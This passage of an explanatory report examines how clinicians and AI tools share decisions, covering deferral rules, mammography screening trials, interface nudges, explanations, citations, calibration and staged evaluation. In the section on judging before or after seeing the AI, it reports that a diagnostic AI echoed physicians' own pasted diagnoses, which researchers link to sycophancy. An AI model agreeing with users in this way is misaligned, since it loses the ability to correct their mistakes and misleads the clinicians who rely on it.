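- L is the penalty for an answer, such as 0 if it is right and 1 if it is wrong;
- c is the cost of the clinician's time, in the same units as L.

Training searches for the rule for choosing r that gives the lowest average loss. The rule can use only what the system knows before anyone decides. If every error costs 1, the best rule sends a case to the clinician when

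her chance of being right − c > the model's chance of being right

If the clinician were equally accurate on every case, the left-hand side would be constant, and the model would simply abstain whenever its confidence fell below her accuracy minus c.

### Routing the deterioration alert

The hypothetical hospital can apply this rule separately to patients with an alert and patients without one. The nurse again corrects half of the tool's errors and overrides a tenth of its right answers.

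| | Patients | Tool alone is right | Nurse using the tool is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 135 | 40 (30%) | 83.5 (62%) |
| No alert | 865 | 855 (99%) | 774.5 (90%) |

The clinician does better than the tool on patients with alerts and worse on those without, so the hospital should ask her to review only the alerts. The table below compares this policy with the two extremes. Its cost column counts each missed patient as nine needless visits, the hospital's usual ratio.

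| | Right decisions | Needless visits | Missed patients | Cost in needless visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool decides every case | 895 | 95 | 10 | 185 |
| Nurse reviews every case | 858 | 133 | 9 | 214 |
| Nurse reviews only alerts | 938.5 | 47.5 | 14 | 173.5 |

Routing produces the largest number of correct decisions at the lowest cost, but it also misses the most patients. The nurse wrongly dismisses 4 true alerts, and nobody checks the 10 patients for whom the alert never fired.

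The cost column excludes the nurse's time, c. Routing saves 11.5 visits compared with full automation but requires 135 checks, so the saving disappears if a ten-minute check costs more than about 9% as much as a needless visit. Reviewing every patient would take 167 hours, compared with 22.5 for routing, and still give worse results.

### Early results on past mammograms

The best-known medical example of learning to defer is CoDoC, which Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues described in 2023 in *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral to clinicians*. CoDoC works alongside an existing model and uses past cases to learn the scores at which clinicians tended to be more reliable than the model. On past mammograms from a UK screening programme, it reduced false positives by 25% without missing more cancers and would have cut clinicians'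 workload by 66%.

A retrospective analysis by Leibig and colleagues also found complementarity when an AI decided the mammograms it was confident about and referred the rest to radiologists. In both studies, the radiologists had read the mammograms under ordinary conditions, so the results do not show how they would read if they knew a model had already picked out the difficult cases.

### What the AI decided in MASAI and PRAIM

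European screening programmes usually have two radiologists read each mammogram. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports on the MASAI trial, which randomly assigned 105,934 Swedish women to standard double reading or AI-supported reading. The AI gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read mammograms scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. Radiologists could see the score from the start, but they turned on the AI's marks around suspicious areas only at the end of their reading.

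The only decision the AI in MASAI made on its own was whether one or two radiologists would read a mammogram. It assigned a single reader to about 92% of the women in its group. Only radiologists could decide to recall a woman for further tests. They were instructed to recall everyone in the AI's extra-high-risk category except obvious false positives, but they recalled only 38.9% of the women in that category.

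In PRAIM, the AI did not decide any woman's case on its own. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports on this study of 461,818 women at 12 German sites. Two radiologists read every mammogram and chose each time whether to use software with AI support. The AI tagged the least suspicious mammograms as normal. If a radiologist judged a mammogram unsuspicious but the AI rated it among the most suspicious, the AI showed an alert, which the radiologist could reject.

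| | MASAI | PRAIM |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Randomised trial | Observational study |
| Decided by the AI alone | One reader or two | Nothing |
| Cancers detected per 1,000 women, with AI / without | 6.4 / 5.0 | 6.7 / 5.7 |
| Women recalled per 1,000, with AI / without | 21 / 19 | 37.4 / 38.3 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women, with AI / without | 1.55 / 1.76 | Awaiting follow-up |
| Reading workload | 44.2% fewer readings | No comparison with the control group |

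Interval cancers are those diagnosed after a normal screening result and before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last screening. They are the best check on whether removing a reader does harm, because they include cancers that both the AI and the radiologist missed. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) gives the final results of the MASAI trial. The interval cancer rate with AI-supported reading was 0.88 times the rate with standard double reading, with a confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The upper end was below 1.20, the trial's limit for calling AI-supported reading no worse, but the trial did not establish that interval cancers became rarer.

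Sensitivity rose from 73.8% to 80.5%, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups. AI-supported reading found 76 more cancers at screening (338 against 262), but Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports only 11 fewer interval cancers (82 against 93). Apart from chance, the other 65 are a mix of cancers that a later screening would have found and cancers that might never have caused harm. Finding either kind raises measured sensitivity, but only finding the first kind earlier can help the patient. Hernström and colleagues found no increase in the lowest-grade tumours confined to the milk ducts, which suggests that harmless cancers do not account for most of the gain.

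PRAIM's comparison depends heavily on statistical adjustment. Some radiologists used the AI software to read the mammograms it had tagged as normal, then switched to their usual software for the rest, which left more of the suspicious cases in the control group. Before adjustment, the recall rate was higher with AI (44.5 per 1,000 against 38.4). After adjustment for the AI's tag and the pair of radiologists, it was slightly lower. Eisemann and colleagues checked the adjustment in several ways and got similar results, but MASAI's randomisation protects better against this kind of bias.

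### Leaving the normal mammograms unread

Eisemann and colleagues also used the PRAIM data to estimate what would happen if the AI alone decided the cases in one risk band. They recalculated the results as though no radiologist had read the mammograms tagged as normal, which were 59.4% of those in the AI group. Detection was still 16.7% higher than in the control group, and recalls were 15.0% lower.

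Automation would have missed the 20 cancers that the radiologists found among these 154,891 mammograms. The radiologists also recalled 1,885 women who turned out not to have cancer. They took an average of 39 seconds to read a normal-tagged mammogram in the AI software. If both readings took that long, they spent about 3,400 hours on these mammograms, or 170 hours for each cancer found. By contrast, alerts about suspicious mammograms led to 204 cancer diagnoses after radiologists had initially seen nothing wrong. A programme short of radiologists could reasonably argue for leaving the normal band unread, as long as it told women it was doing so.

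The recalculation assumes that radiologists would read the remaining mammograms exactly as they did in the study. It also counts only the cancers they found, so cancers in the normal band that both the AI and the radiologists missed will appear only in the follow-up data.

### Choosing between automation and assistance

A hospital that sends a case to a clinician must also decide whether to show her the model's prediction. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky studied both choices together in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, using their online fact-checking experiment. Their method measures how often people are right at each level of AI confidence they are shown and compares this with the AI's accuracy. It does not require a theory of how people think.

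The best policy in the experiment automated the cases where the AI was confident and sent people the uncertain ones along with the AI's prediction. Nearly all of the benefit came from automation rather than from showing people the prediction, which fits the participants' tendency to give the prediction too little weight. The participants were not experts with private information about the cases, so the result may not apply to clinicians on a ward.

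Gao and colleagues tested a new allocation policy on readings by 159 of the radiologists in the chest X-ray experiment by Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues. The policy assigns each X-ray to the AI, an unaided radiologist or a radiologist who sees the AI's prediction. An answer's score is one minus the gap between the stated probability and the truth, with a penalty, c, subtracted if a radiologist took part.

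Gao and colleagues assumed values of c from 0 to 0.20 and did not measure anyone's time. When c is 0.02, a radiologist is worth involving only if she brings the probability at least two percentage points closer to the truth. The table shows the share of cases sent to radiologists and the score after the deduction for their time, for hazy areas in the lungs (airspace opacity) and for abnormalities of the heart or central chest.

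| Assumed cost | Lungs: share sent | Lungs: net score | Heart or central chest: share sent | Heart or central chest: net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 94% | 0.795 | 79% | 0.768 |
| 0.02 | 54% | 0.763 | 2% | 0.767 |
| 0.05 | 8% | 0.716 | 0% | 0.768 |
| 0.10 or 0.20 | 0% | 0.697 | 0% | 0.768 |

The policy matched or beat the best single choice for all cases at every cost of radiologists' time, by an average of 0.025 when that time was free. But the comparison used the same choice for both conditions. For the heart and central chest, the AI alone scored 0.768, so the policy gained nothing by sending 79% of those cases to radiologists. For the lungs at a cost of 0.05, giving every case to a radiologist with AI support would have scored 0.721, slightly more than the policy's 0.716. A hospital could therefore have done about as well with one fixed rule per condition, if it had known the right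 rules beforehand. The test included only 65 X-rays, so small differences may not mean much.

### When the rule changes the clinician

An allocation rule relies on an estimate of how accurate clinicians will be on the cases they receive, and introducing the rule can change that accuracy. Liu and colleagues describe deploying a predictive tool as, in effect, a change of policy in how decision-makers operate. In the deterioration example, routing cases to the nurse is better than full automation only while she corrects at least 38% of the false alerts. If a shift made up entirely of alerts tired her so much that she corrected 35% instead of 50%, the hospital would do better to send the team every time.

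The change can also be for the better. MASAI showed radiologists the risk scores partly so that they would expect few cancers in the low band and more in the high one. Hernström and colleagues call this expectation a beneficial bias. The gain in detection was about 20% in the interim analysis of the first 80,033 women, which *Augmentation or erosion?* reports, and 29% in the whole trial. Hernström and colleagues suggest that the gain grew because radiologists learned to work with the AI and came to trust it more. Chance could also explain the difference, because the interim confidence interval included 29%.

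Gao and colleagues account for part of this problem by treating how the AI's output appears on screen as one of the choices, with its own effect on the clinician. However, they assume that clinicians keep responding to each display as they did in the past data. The radiologists who came to accept more of the pulmonary-embolism tool's findings would violate that assumption. The method also needs past examples of every option in every kind of case, which a hospital that has always followed one procedure will not have.

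### Harder cases for the clinician

A clinician's average accuracy is higher than her accuracy on the cases a model passes to her. The nurse in the example correctly assesses 86% of all patients but only 62% of those with alerts. A hospital that planned around the higher figure would find her less accurate on those cases than it expected, even if she worked as well as before.

Harder cases also take longer to read. In PRAIM, the average reading took 39 seconds for mammograms tagged as normal and 67 seconds for the others. Removing the 59% tagged as normal would save about 46% of reading time, and the remaining mammograms would take a third longer to read, on average, than the full set did.

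Some cases that are difficult for the model are also too difficult for the clinician. In *From Few-Shot Segmentation to Clinician-in-the-Loop Medical Image Analysis*, a perspective article on software that outlines structures in scans, Zhu (2026) points out that learning to defer predicts where the model will err but not whether a person could correct the error. If a boundary is too blurred for anyone to draw, sending the scan to a radiologist takes up her time without improving the outline. Zhu proposes that a system should ask for help only when a limited correction could produce a clinically better result, but has not yet tested this with clinicians.

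### Errors that nobody sees

Abstention and risk-band automation protect patients only if the model has low confidence when it is wrong. Zhu argues that confidence estimates are least reliable on rare cases and after a change of scanner or hospital. A system that relies on these estimates may interrupt clinicians with unusual scans that are easy to read. It may also release confident but wrong results for difficult scans that look familiar.

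A clinician who reads every case has a chance to catch such an error, but in an unread band it is recorded as a normal result. The 20 cancers in PRAIM's normal band are known only because radiologists read mammograms that an automated programme would have skipped. If nobody had read them, the programme would have recorded no recalls and no cancers in that band, and the AI would have appeared to make no errors there until some of the women developed symptoms.

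Research on AI accuracy can have the same limitation. *Frequency and characteristics of errors by artificial intelligence (AI) in reading screening*, a systematic review, found that two of six studies of error rates counted only cancers detected at screening, so they did not count a cancer found later as a miss.

A programme could ask radiologists to read a random sample of the cleared mammograms, but errors this rare are hard to find. PRAIM's rate was one detectable cancer in about 7,700 mammograms tagged normal, so a 5% sample of all the mammograms tagged normal in the study would have contained one cancer on average. A sample that size could reveal a collapse in the model's accuracy but probably not a doubling of its error rate.

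### Who sets the threshold

A radiologist has no control, as defined here, over a mammogram that the system clears without her. Whoever sets the threshold for clearing mammograms has that control, and makes one decision for thousands of patients. The review *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer imaging* describes an early study by Rodriguez-Ruiz and colleagues in which one threshold would have reduced the reading workload by 17% but left 1% of the mammograms with cancer unread. Whether a programme should accept this trade-off depends on how it weighs a missed cancer against a radiologist's time, which is a value judgement.

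A fixed threshold can also divide cases differently than expected. The developers of the AI in MASAI had calibrated it to give each score to about a tenth of mammograms, but only 7.2% received a 10 and therefore a second reader. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports a trial run of Google's mammography AI at 12 National Health Service sites, where the new data differed enough from the old that the threshold needed recalibration. In a programme where radiologists don't read mammograms in one score band, a shift like this would change which women's mammograms go unread.

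The assumed cost of human time can have an even larger effect. In the chest X-ray test, raising c from 0 to 0.05 cut the share of lung cases that radiologists saw from 94% to 8%. Gao and colleagues designed their system so that a hospital can change c without retraining the model. This helps when specialists are scarce, but an administrator could also remove radiologists from most of these decisions by changing one number.

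## Interface designs meant to keep clinicians' judgment active

When a case reaches a clinician, the screen in front of her can make her more or less likely to question the tool. Designers can hold back the recommendation until she has given her own answer, add a prompt or warning, explain the recommendation, or show how uncertain it is. All of these are meant to raise the correct override rate, d, but they can raise the harmful override rate, w, too. In that case joint accuracy improves only if

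(1 − a) × increase in d > a × increase in w

If a tool is right 90% of the time, a one-point rise in the rate of harmful overrides cancels a nine-point rise in the rate of correct ones. When the hypothetical deterioration alert fires, a prompt to doubt it would raise accuracy even if the harmful override rate rose two points for each point the correct override rate rose. When the alert does not fire, the prompt would raise accuracy only if the correct override rate rose more than 85 points for each point the harmful override rate rose.

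### Judging before or after seeing the AI

Clinicians who commit to an answer before seeing the AI's have something to compare it with, which should raise d. They may also cling to their answer when the AI is right, which would raise w. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, by Everett, Bunning and colleagues, tested a customised GPT system and compared physicians who answered before seeing the AI's answer with physicians who saw it first. The AI-first group scored three points higher overall, but that difference could be due to chance, and the trial was only large enough to detect a difference of about 10 points. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts of the answer that would affect a patient, the AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher (confidence interval 1.1 to 16).

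In the judge-first group, Everett and colleagues compared each physician's answers before and after the AI's opinion. Scores rose in 36% of cases and fell in 8%. In total, the physicians gained 102 points and lost 13, so they took much more good advice than bad. No group reconsidered its answers without the AI, so some of the gain may have come from looking at the case a second time.

Having physicians judge first also had an unexpected effect on the AI. Physicians pasted their own answers into the system along with the case, and the system was supposed to ignore them when generating its own. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list included all three of the physician's diagnoses 48% of the time when the physician had gone first, but only 3% when the AI had. Everett and colleagues connect this with sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with their users. The trial therefore can't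 separate the effect of judging first from the effect of showing the AI the physician's answer. A hospital could avoid the second effect, which makes the AI less able to correct a physician's mistakes, by withholding the physician's answer until the AI had finished.

Other evidence on judging first is mixed. In interviews for *Towards accurate differential diagnosis with large language models*, a study of Google's AMIE system, clinicians who judged first tended to stick to their original list of diagnoses. In the heart-sound experiment, the judge-first group did worse than the other group once the AI was always wrong. By contrast, HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* describes a 2026 experiment on skin disease in which people relied more on the AI if they saw its explanation before forming their own view. More reliance is harmful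 only when the advice is wrong, and the system that Everett and colleagues tested scored about 90% by itself, so judging first would prevent few errors with a tool that accurate. A hospital might still want physicians to judge first to maintain their skills, but a one-hour session could not test that benefit.

Judging first may also take longer. Physicians who judged first averaged 688 seconds per case, compared with 631 in the other group, a difference that could be due to chance. When the researchers excluded six physicians who had not followed the instructions, the judge-first average rose to 723 seconds and the difference became statistically significant.

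### Forcing a second thought

Asking for the user's answer first is one kind of cognitive forcing, a design that interrupts quick acceptance to make the user think. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the idea to checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" in medicine and aviation. It describes an earlier experiment in which people who had to consider why the AI might be wrong relied on it less than people who saw ordinary explanations. Users often found the most effective designs for reducing overreliance frustrating or cumbersome.

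But forcing designs don't always work. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study with 373 participants in which three of them failed to reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations on psychiatric judgments of a patient's risk of violence. They failed particularly among people who don't much enjoy effortful thinking (those with a low "need for cognition"), who may well be the users the designers most wanted to reach.

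A prompt that makes clinicians think harder can still lower accuracy. Suppose a prompt raises the share of the tool's errors that clinicians correct (d) from 30% to 50%, and the share of its right answers that they wrongly override (w) from 2% to 5%. If the tool is right 80% of the time, clinicians correct 4 more errors per 100 cases and wrongly override 2.4 more right answers, a net gain of 1.6 correct decisions. If the tool is right 90% of the time, they correct 2 more errors and override 2.7 more right answers, a net loss of 0.7.

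### A nudge with a traffic light

A warning that appears only on doubtful cases should disturb fewer correct decisions. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested a nudge of this kind in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. They randomly assigned 72 physicians with AI training to work through six written cases with or without the nudge. All could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, but the researchers had planted serious errors in the recommendations for three of the cases. The nudge combined a statement of ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark with a rating of each recommendation, shown as a number and a coloured traffic light. The rating averaged the verdicts of three language models from different families.

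Physicians with the nudge scored 7.6 percentage points higher, with a confidence interval from 1.4 to 13.9. This difference combines cases where the recommendation was right with cases where it was wrong, so different changes in the two override rates could produce it. The table gives three hypothetical examples, with the effect each would have if the recommendations were right 90% of the time instead of half the time.

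| Change in score when advice is wrong | Change in score when advice is right | Average in the trial | Average if 90% of advice is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| +7.6 | +7.6 | +7.6 | +7.6 |
| +15.2 | 0 | +7.6 | +1.5 |
| +20 | −4.8 | +7.6 | −2.3 |

In the last row, a nudge that clearly helped in the trial would slightly worsen performance in an ordinary clinic. Scoring the two kinds of case separately would show which row is closest.

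It is also uncertain how much the nudge kept physicians' own judgment active. A red light reflects the opinions of three other models, so a physician could improve her score by following it without thinking harder about the patient. That improvement would still be useful, but it would come from better information. It might not carry over fully to ordinary errors, because other models may easily detect a mistake that a researcher has planted in ChatGPT's answer but share the mistakes that ChatGPT makes naturally.

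### Explanations

An explanation is supposed to raise d by revealing flaws in wrong recommendations, and to lower w by giving doubting clinicians good reason to accept correct ones. Early evidence for the first effect was discouraging. In a 2023 *JAMA* trial by Jabbour and colleagues, which used written patient cases, explanations did not offset the harm that a biased model did to clinicians' diagnoses. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with the AI's prediction, and 88.5% when the system also highlighted the regions behind it, though the last gain could have been due to chance.

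Some studies can't detect harm from explanations. In *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening*, participants saw only correct advice, so anything that made them more likely to agree with the advice would raise accuracy.

Language models can explain their output in ordinary prose, and the format of the explanation seems to matter. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026), Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues had 101 US radiologists diagnose 20 cases each, either without AI or with GPT-4's output in one of three formats. The ranges in the table depend on whether the explanation was correct.

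| Format | AI's first diagnosis right | Gain over no AI | Right diagnoses followed | Wrong diagnoses followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A diagnosis with little or no explanation | 75% | 5.0 points (may be chance) | 81% to 90% | 25% to 31% |
| Five ranked diagnoses, each with a short reason | 65% | 2.5 points (may be chance) | 75% to 88% | 63% to 80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning towards one diagnosis | 80% | 12.2 points | 91% to 94% | 30% |

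The ranked list did worst, although it most resembles how doctors are taught to reason. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five options seems complete, so radiologists stop looking for others.

They attribute the success of step-by-step reasoning to radiologists' being better able to judge whether the AI was right. Both columns fit that account when step-by-step reasoning is compared with the ranked list. Only one fits when it is compared with the bare diagnosis, because radiologists followed more of the right answers but resisted the wrong ones no better. The step-by-step reasoning seems to have lowered w and left d about the same.

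Part of the gain also came from the AI being more accurate when it gave step-by-step reasoning. It was right on 80% of the 20 cases in that format and 75% when it gave only a diagnosis. That difference is a single case, but it could account for as much as 5 of the 7.2 points between the two formats. Step-by-step reasoning still had an advantage after a statistical adjustment for whether the AI's output was correct. But when the researchers kept only the cases on which all three formats were right or all three were wrong, they found no significant advantage. They note that this check excludes the cases where the format could have helped most. The figures for wrong diagnoses are also uncertain, because the step-by-step version made only four mistakes for radiologists to catch.

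In the skin-disease experiment, by contrast, clinicians did best when they saw the prediction with no explanation, according to HospiMedica. MIT IMES's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* adds that non-experts trusted a language model's explanations whether they were right or wrong, and found vague ones more convincing. *AI Watchdog* cites five studies with 731 participants that may reconcile these results. In those studies, explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the problem from scratch. A radiologist can check each step of an argument against the scan and the patient's history, but checking a written explanation of a rash may take at least as long as diagnosing the rash without it.

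### When a citation makes a wrong answer look right

Citations should make an answer easy to check, because the clinician can read the sources herself. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, tested this with CORA, a system that answers dermatology questions and shows passages from guidelines and a textbook. Forty-six physicians each answered 16 questions. After seeing CORA's answers and sources, they rated whether each passage supported the answer and could revise their own answers. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, as physicians corrected 110 errors and introduced 23.

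Their behaviour depended heavily on whether they thought at least one passage supported CORA's answer.

| | Passage seemed to support CORA | No passage seemed to |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, CORA right: physician switched | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| Physician right, CORA wrong: physician held firm | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

Chanda and colleagues regard the 35% as a safety risk, since a passage on the right disease or drug can lead a physician to abandon a correct answer even when it proves nothing. But when a passage seemed supportive, physicians more often made the opposite mistake. They kept a wrong answer when they should have switched 28 times, and switched from a right answer to a wrong one 15 times. Had they switched every time, they would have corrected 121 errors and introduced 23, a net gain of 98 correct answers instead of the 78 they achieved. To do more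 good than harm, a design that made physicians more suspicious of answers that seemed supported could barely reduce their acceptance of correct ones, unless the errors they let through were much more dangerous than the ones they corrected.

CORA was right on 93% of questions when most physicians judged that the passages supported its answer and on 66% when they did not, so it was reasonable to rely on it more in the first case. It is less clear whether the passages caused physicians to defer to CORA, because physicians rated the passages after seeing the answer, and those already partly persuaded by it may have been more likely to see support. The 35% figure also rests on only 23 decisions. Chanda and colleagues propose experiments that pair right and wrong answers with good, irrelevant and contradictory sources.

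### Confidence figures and local calibration

Clinicians in the AMIE interviews wanted the model to indicate when its output was uncertain. A confidence figure can help them choose which recommendations to override, but only if it varies from case to case and matches how often the model is right.

Suppose a tool is right in 90 of 100 cases, and a clinician working alone is right in 80, with the same accuracy on easy and hard cases. A label of "90%" on every case is accurate but useless to her, because it doesn't show her when to prefer her own answer. Now suppose the tool correctly displays a 97% chance of being right on 80 of the cases and 62% on the other 20. If she accepts the tool's answers in the first group and decides the second herself, joint accuracy is 93.6%. If the hospital then moves the tool to a clinic where the answers marked 97% are right only 75% of the time, the same approach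 gives 76% accuracy, below the 80% she would achieve alone.

Risk figures can become wrong in a new place even when the model detects disease as well as before. On the healthier ward, where only 10 patients in 1,000 deteriorate, a flag from the deterioration alert means a risk of 7.5% instead of about 30%. A screen that still displayed 30% there would send nurses to patients who fall below the hospital's 10% threshold. If sensitivity and specificity have stayed the same, the hospital can correct the figure:

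local odds = displayed odds × (local odds of deterioration ÷ original odds of deterioration)

The displayed odds are 40:95, or 0.42. The odds of deterioration have fallen from 50:950 to 10:990, and reducing the displayed odds by the same factor gives local odds of 0.08, which is the 7.5% risk. If the new ward also measures vital signs less often or treats a different mix of diseases, sensitivity and specificity may change too, and the hospital has to compare predictions with its own patients' outcomes.

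The nudge trial has a similar problem. The first part of the nudge reported ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, but the physicians saw six recommendations, half of them wrong. A high benchmark figure would have been a poor guide to those six, so the case-by-case rating probably accounted for most of the nudge's effect, though the trial tested the two parts only together. Agreement among three models that may share mistakes isn't a calibrated probability either. None of these trials isolates the effect of a well-calibrated confidence figure on clinicians' overrides.

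### The cost of friction

Clinicians' opinions of a design are a poor guide to how well it works. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, nearly all the physicians in both groups enjoyed using the system. Spitzer and colleagues found that formats with very different results received similar ratings of helpfulness. Chanda and colleagues cite a study in which even randomly chosen citations raised people's stated trust in an answer.

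Time is a better measure. Suppose a ward has just enough nursing time to answer all 135 deterioration alerts at ten minutes each. A prompt that adds one minute to each response leaves time for only about 123. If the nurses skip the other 12 at random, 3 or 4 deteriorating patients get no visit. Suppose also that, without the prompt, the nurses wrongly dismissed a tenth of the true alerts and so missed 4 patients. The prompt must then eliminate nearly all of those mistakes just to reach as many patients as before.

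Clinicians can also respond to friction by abandoning the tool, as most practices did with the AI stethoscope. In the earlier example of an adjustable tool, clinicians were right in 87% of cases with it and 75% without it. They used it in 80% of cases, so their overall accuracy was 84.6%. If a forcing step raised accuracy with the tool to 89% but cut use to 60%, overall accuracy would fall to 83.4%. At 60% use, accuracy with the tool would have to reach 91% to bring overall accuracy back to 84.6%.

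Jacobs, He and colleagues interviewed primary care clinicians in 2020 about a proposed tool for choosing antidepressants (*Designing AI for Trust and Collaboration in Time-Constrained Medical Decisions*). An average US primary care appointment lasts about 20 minutes, and the clinicians did not want to decide each time they used the software whether to trust it. Jacobs and colleagues recommend explanations that appear on demand and compare the tool's advice with current standards of care.

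A hospital could limit its prompts in the same way. With the tool that is right in 97% of its confident cases and 62% of its uncertain ones, if a prompt on confident cases makes clinicians override correct advice one percentage point more often, it must also make them override wrong advice about 32 points more often to break even. On uncertain cases, an increase of less than two points is enough. Showing the prompt only on the 20 uncertain cases would remove four-fifths of the interruptions, but it would not help clinicians catch the 2 or 3 errors among the 80 confident ones.

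## Evaluating and monitoring the tool together with its users

A hospital needs to know what happens to its own patients when its own staff use the tool. An AUROC measures only how well the model ranks patients, and a trial on written cases shows only how clinicians react to what they see on a screen. The hospital has to evaluate the tool in stages, because the studies cheap and safe enough to run first leave out the clinicians, the patients' outcomes or both.

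| Stage | What the hospital can learn | What it still won't know |
|---|---|---|
| Retrospective validation on past records | Ranking, calibration and number of alerts for its own patients | Whether the software works on live data; how clinicians will respond |
| Silent running, with the output hidden | The same measures on live data, before anyone can respond | How clinicians will respond |
| Reader study or simulation with planted errors | Correct and harmful override rates (d and w) | Whether staff behave the same way on a busy shift |
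| Randomised or stepped introduction | The effect on patients' outcomes | Whether the effect will last |
| Continuing surveillance | Changes in alerts, overrides and outcomes | What caused the changes |

*Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation* (Fosset, Pensier and colleagues, 2026) recommends a similar sequence but would let a low-risk tool skip the trials if it has performed stably elsewhere. A deterioration alert is unlikely to count as low-risk, because staff who rely on it may overlook a patient in danger when it does not go off.

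### Testing before the tool affects patients

Many hospitals don't complete even the first stage. Bielick, Awwad and colleagues (2026), in *Moving beyond the benchmarks*, report that of 2,425 US hospitals using predictive models, 61% evaluated accuracy locally and 44% checked for bias. (The 61% is lower than the 82% in the 2024 hospital survey, possibly because it counts only checks on local data.) Rural hospitals and those serving deprived areas did less of this evaluation than well-resourced ones. Bielick and colleagues suggest that small hospitals pool their data, and question whether a hospital that cannot afford to evaluate a tool should use it.

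Past records also can't reveal practical failures. Fosset and colleagues describe a system for detecting diabetic eye disease that matched specialists on stored images. In clinics in Thailand, poor lighting and slow internet connections made it reject images or time out.

Silent running can expose some of these failures. The Duke Institute for Health Innovation validated its deterioration model prospectively throughout 2024, before the model went live in May 2025. A long run matters because deterioration is rare. If the invented hospital ran its alert silently for 1,000 patients, 50 would deteriorate, and the 95% confidence interval around a sensitivity of 80% would be about 69% to 91%. Silent running also gives the hospital outcomes that the tool could not have influenced, and the hospital should keep these for testing later versions.

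Wilson, Natali and colleagues argue in *Dimensions of Human-Machine Combination* that an evaluation can predict success in practice only if clinicians have to respond to the tool, and they found few prospective studies of that kind. A hospital can begin with a planted-error test on past cases whose answers it knows. The hospital mixes right and wrong recommendations, preferably using mistakes the tool actually made, and measures d and w separately.

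The overall score on such a test can mislead. Suppose that nurses see 100 right recommendations and 100 wrong ones, wrongly override 8 of the right ones and correct 60 of the wrong ones. They make the right decision in 76% of the test cases. If the tool is right 95% of the time in practice, the same override rates give a joint accuracy of

0.95 × 0.92 + 0.05 × 0.60 = 90.4%

The nurses would therefore do worse than the tool alone, although they did much better than it in the test. Even 90.4% may be optimistic, because people who often see errors have more reason to look for them. The hospital could fix this by making errors as rare in the test as they are on the ward, but it would then need 2,000 cases to include 100 errors. It could spread these cases over several months of training sessions, separate from current patients' records.

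### Net benefit when staff answer only some alerts

The deterioration alert's net benefit of 0.029, which weighs its true alerts against its false ones, assumes that nurses answer every alert. If they answer a share r of the true alerts and a share s of the false ones, the net benefit in use is

r × (true alerts ÷ patients) − s × (false alerts ÷ patients) × t ÷ (1 − t)

where t is the alert threshold, here 10%.

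| Nurses' response | True alerts answered | False alerts answered | Net benefit in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every alert | 40 | 95 | 0.029 |
| 80% of alerts, at random | 32 | 76 | 0.024 |
| 90% of true alerts, 50% of false ones | 36 | 47.5 | 0.031 |
| 50% of true alerts, 80% of false ones | 20 | 76 | 0.012 |

Ignoring a fifth of the alerts at random reduces the net benefit by a fifth. Nurses who choose well which alerts to answer can raise it above what the hospital would get if they answered every alert, while nurses who choose badly can lose more than half of it, even with the same model. The formula leaves out the time nurses spend reading alerts they dismiss and any loss of attention to patients without alerts. It also counts the patients found without measuring how many are saved, so a hospital has to compare patients treated with and without the tool to learn how it affects outcomes.

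### Randomising patients, clinicians or sites

Trials that randomise individual patients need the fewest patients. If nurses answer 80% of alerts and treatment works half the time, the alert lowers the deterioration rate from 5% to 3.4%. A trial with the usual 80% chance of detecting that difference needs about 2,460 patients in each group. If nurses answer 40% of alerts, the rate falls to 4.2%, and each group needs about 10,800 patients.

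ReachMD describes a trial in a Dutch emergency department that randomized 1,303 patients individually. For 644 of them, doctors could see a score that predicted death within 31 days, but only after completing their own assessment and a preliminary plan. Management rarely changed, and admissions, length of stay and use of intensive care were similar in the two groups. This timing kept the doctors' first judgment independent, but it may also have limited the score's influence.

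In this design, the same clinician treats patients in both groups, which can bias the trial's estimate of the tool's effect. A nurse who has seen many alerts may learn which combinations of signs precede deterioration and look for them in patients whose alerts the trial hides. The control patients then benefit from the tool too, and the trial underestimates its effect. The nurse may instead come to depend on the alerts and watch less closely when they are absent, which would harm the control patients and make the tool look better than it is.

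Randomising clinicians keeps what each one learns within one trial group, although colleagues still talk and share patients. Randomising whole wards or sites separates the groups further. Sometimes the software limits which units researchers can randomise. In *Real-Time Prescription Benefit Tool Availability and Prescription Medication Fill Rates*, researchers randomised groups of outpatient clinicians because those were the smallest units for which they could change the record system's settings.

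Patients on the same ward share staff and habits, so each one adds less information than an independent patient would. A trial that randomises wards must therefore be larger by a factor of

1 + (patients per ward − 1) × ICC

where the ICC (intracluster correlation) is the share of the variation in outcomes that lies between wards. With 500 patients per ward and an ICC of only 0.01, the factor is about 6, and the deterioration trial would need almost 15,000 patients in each group instead of 2,460.

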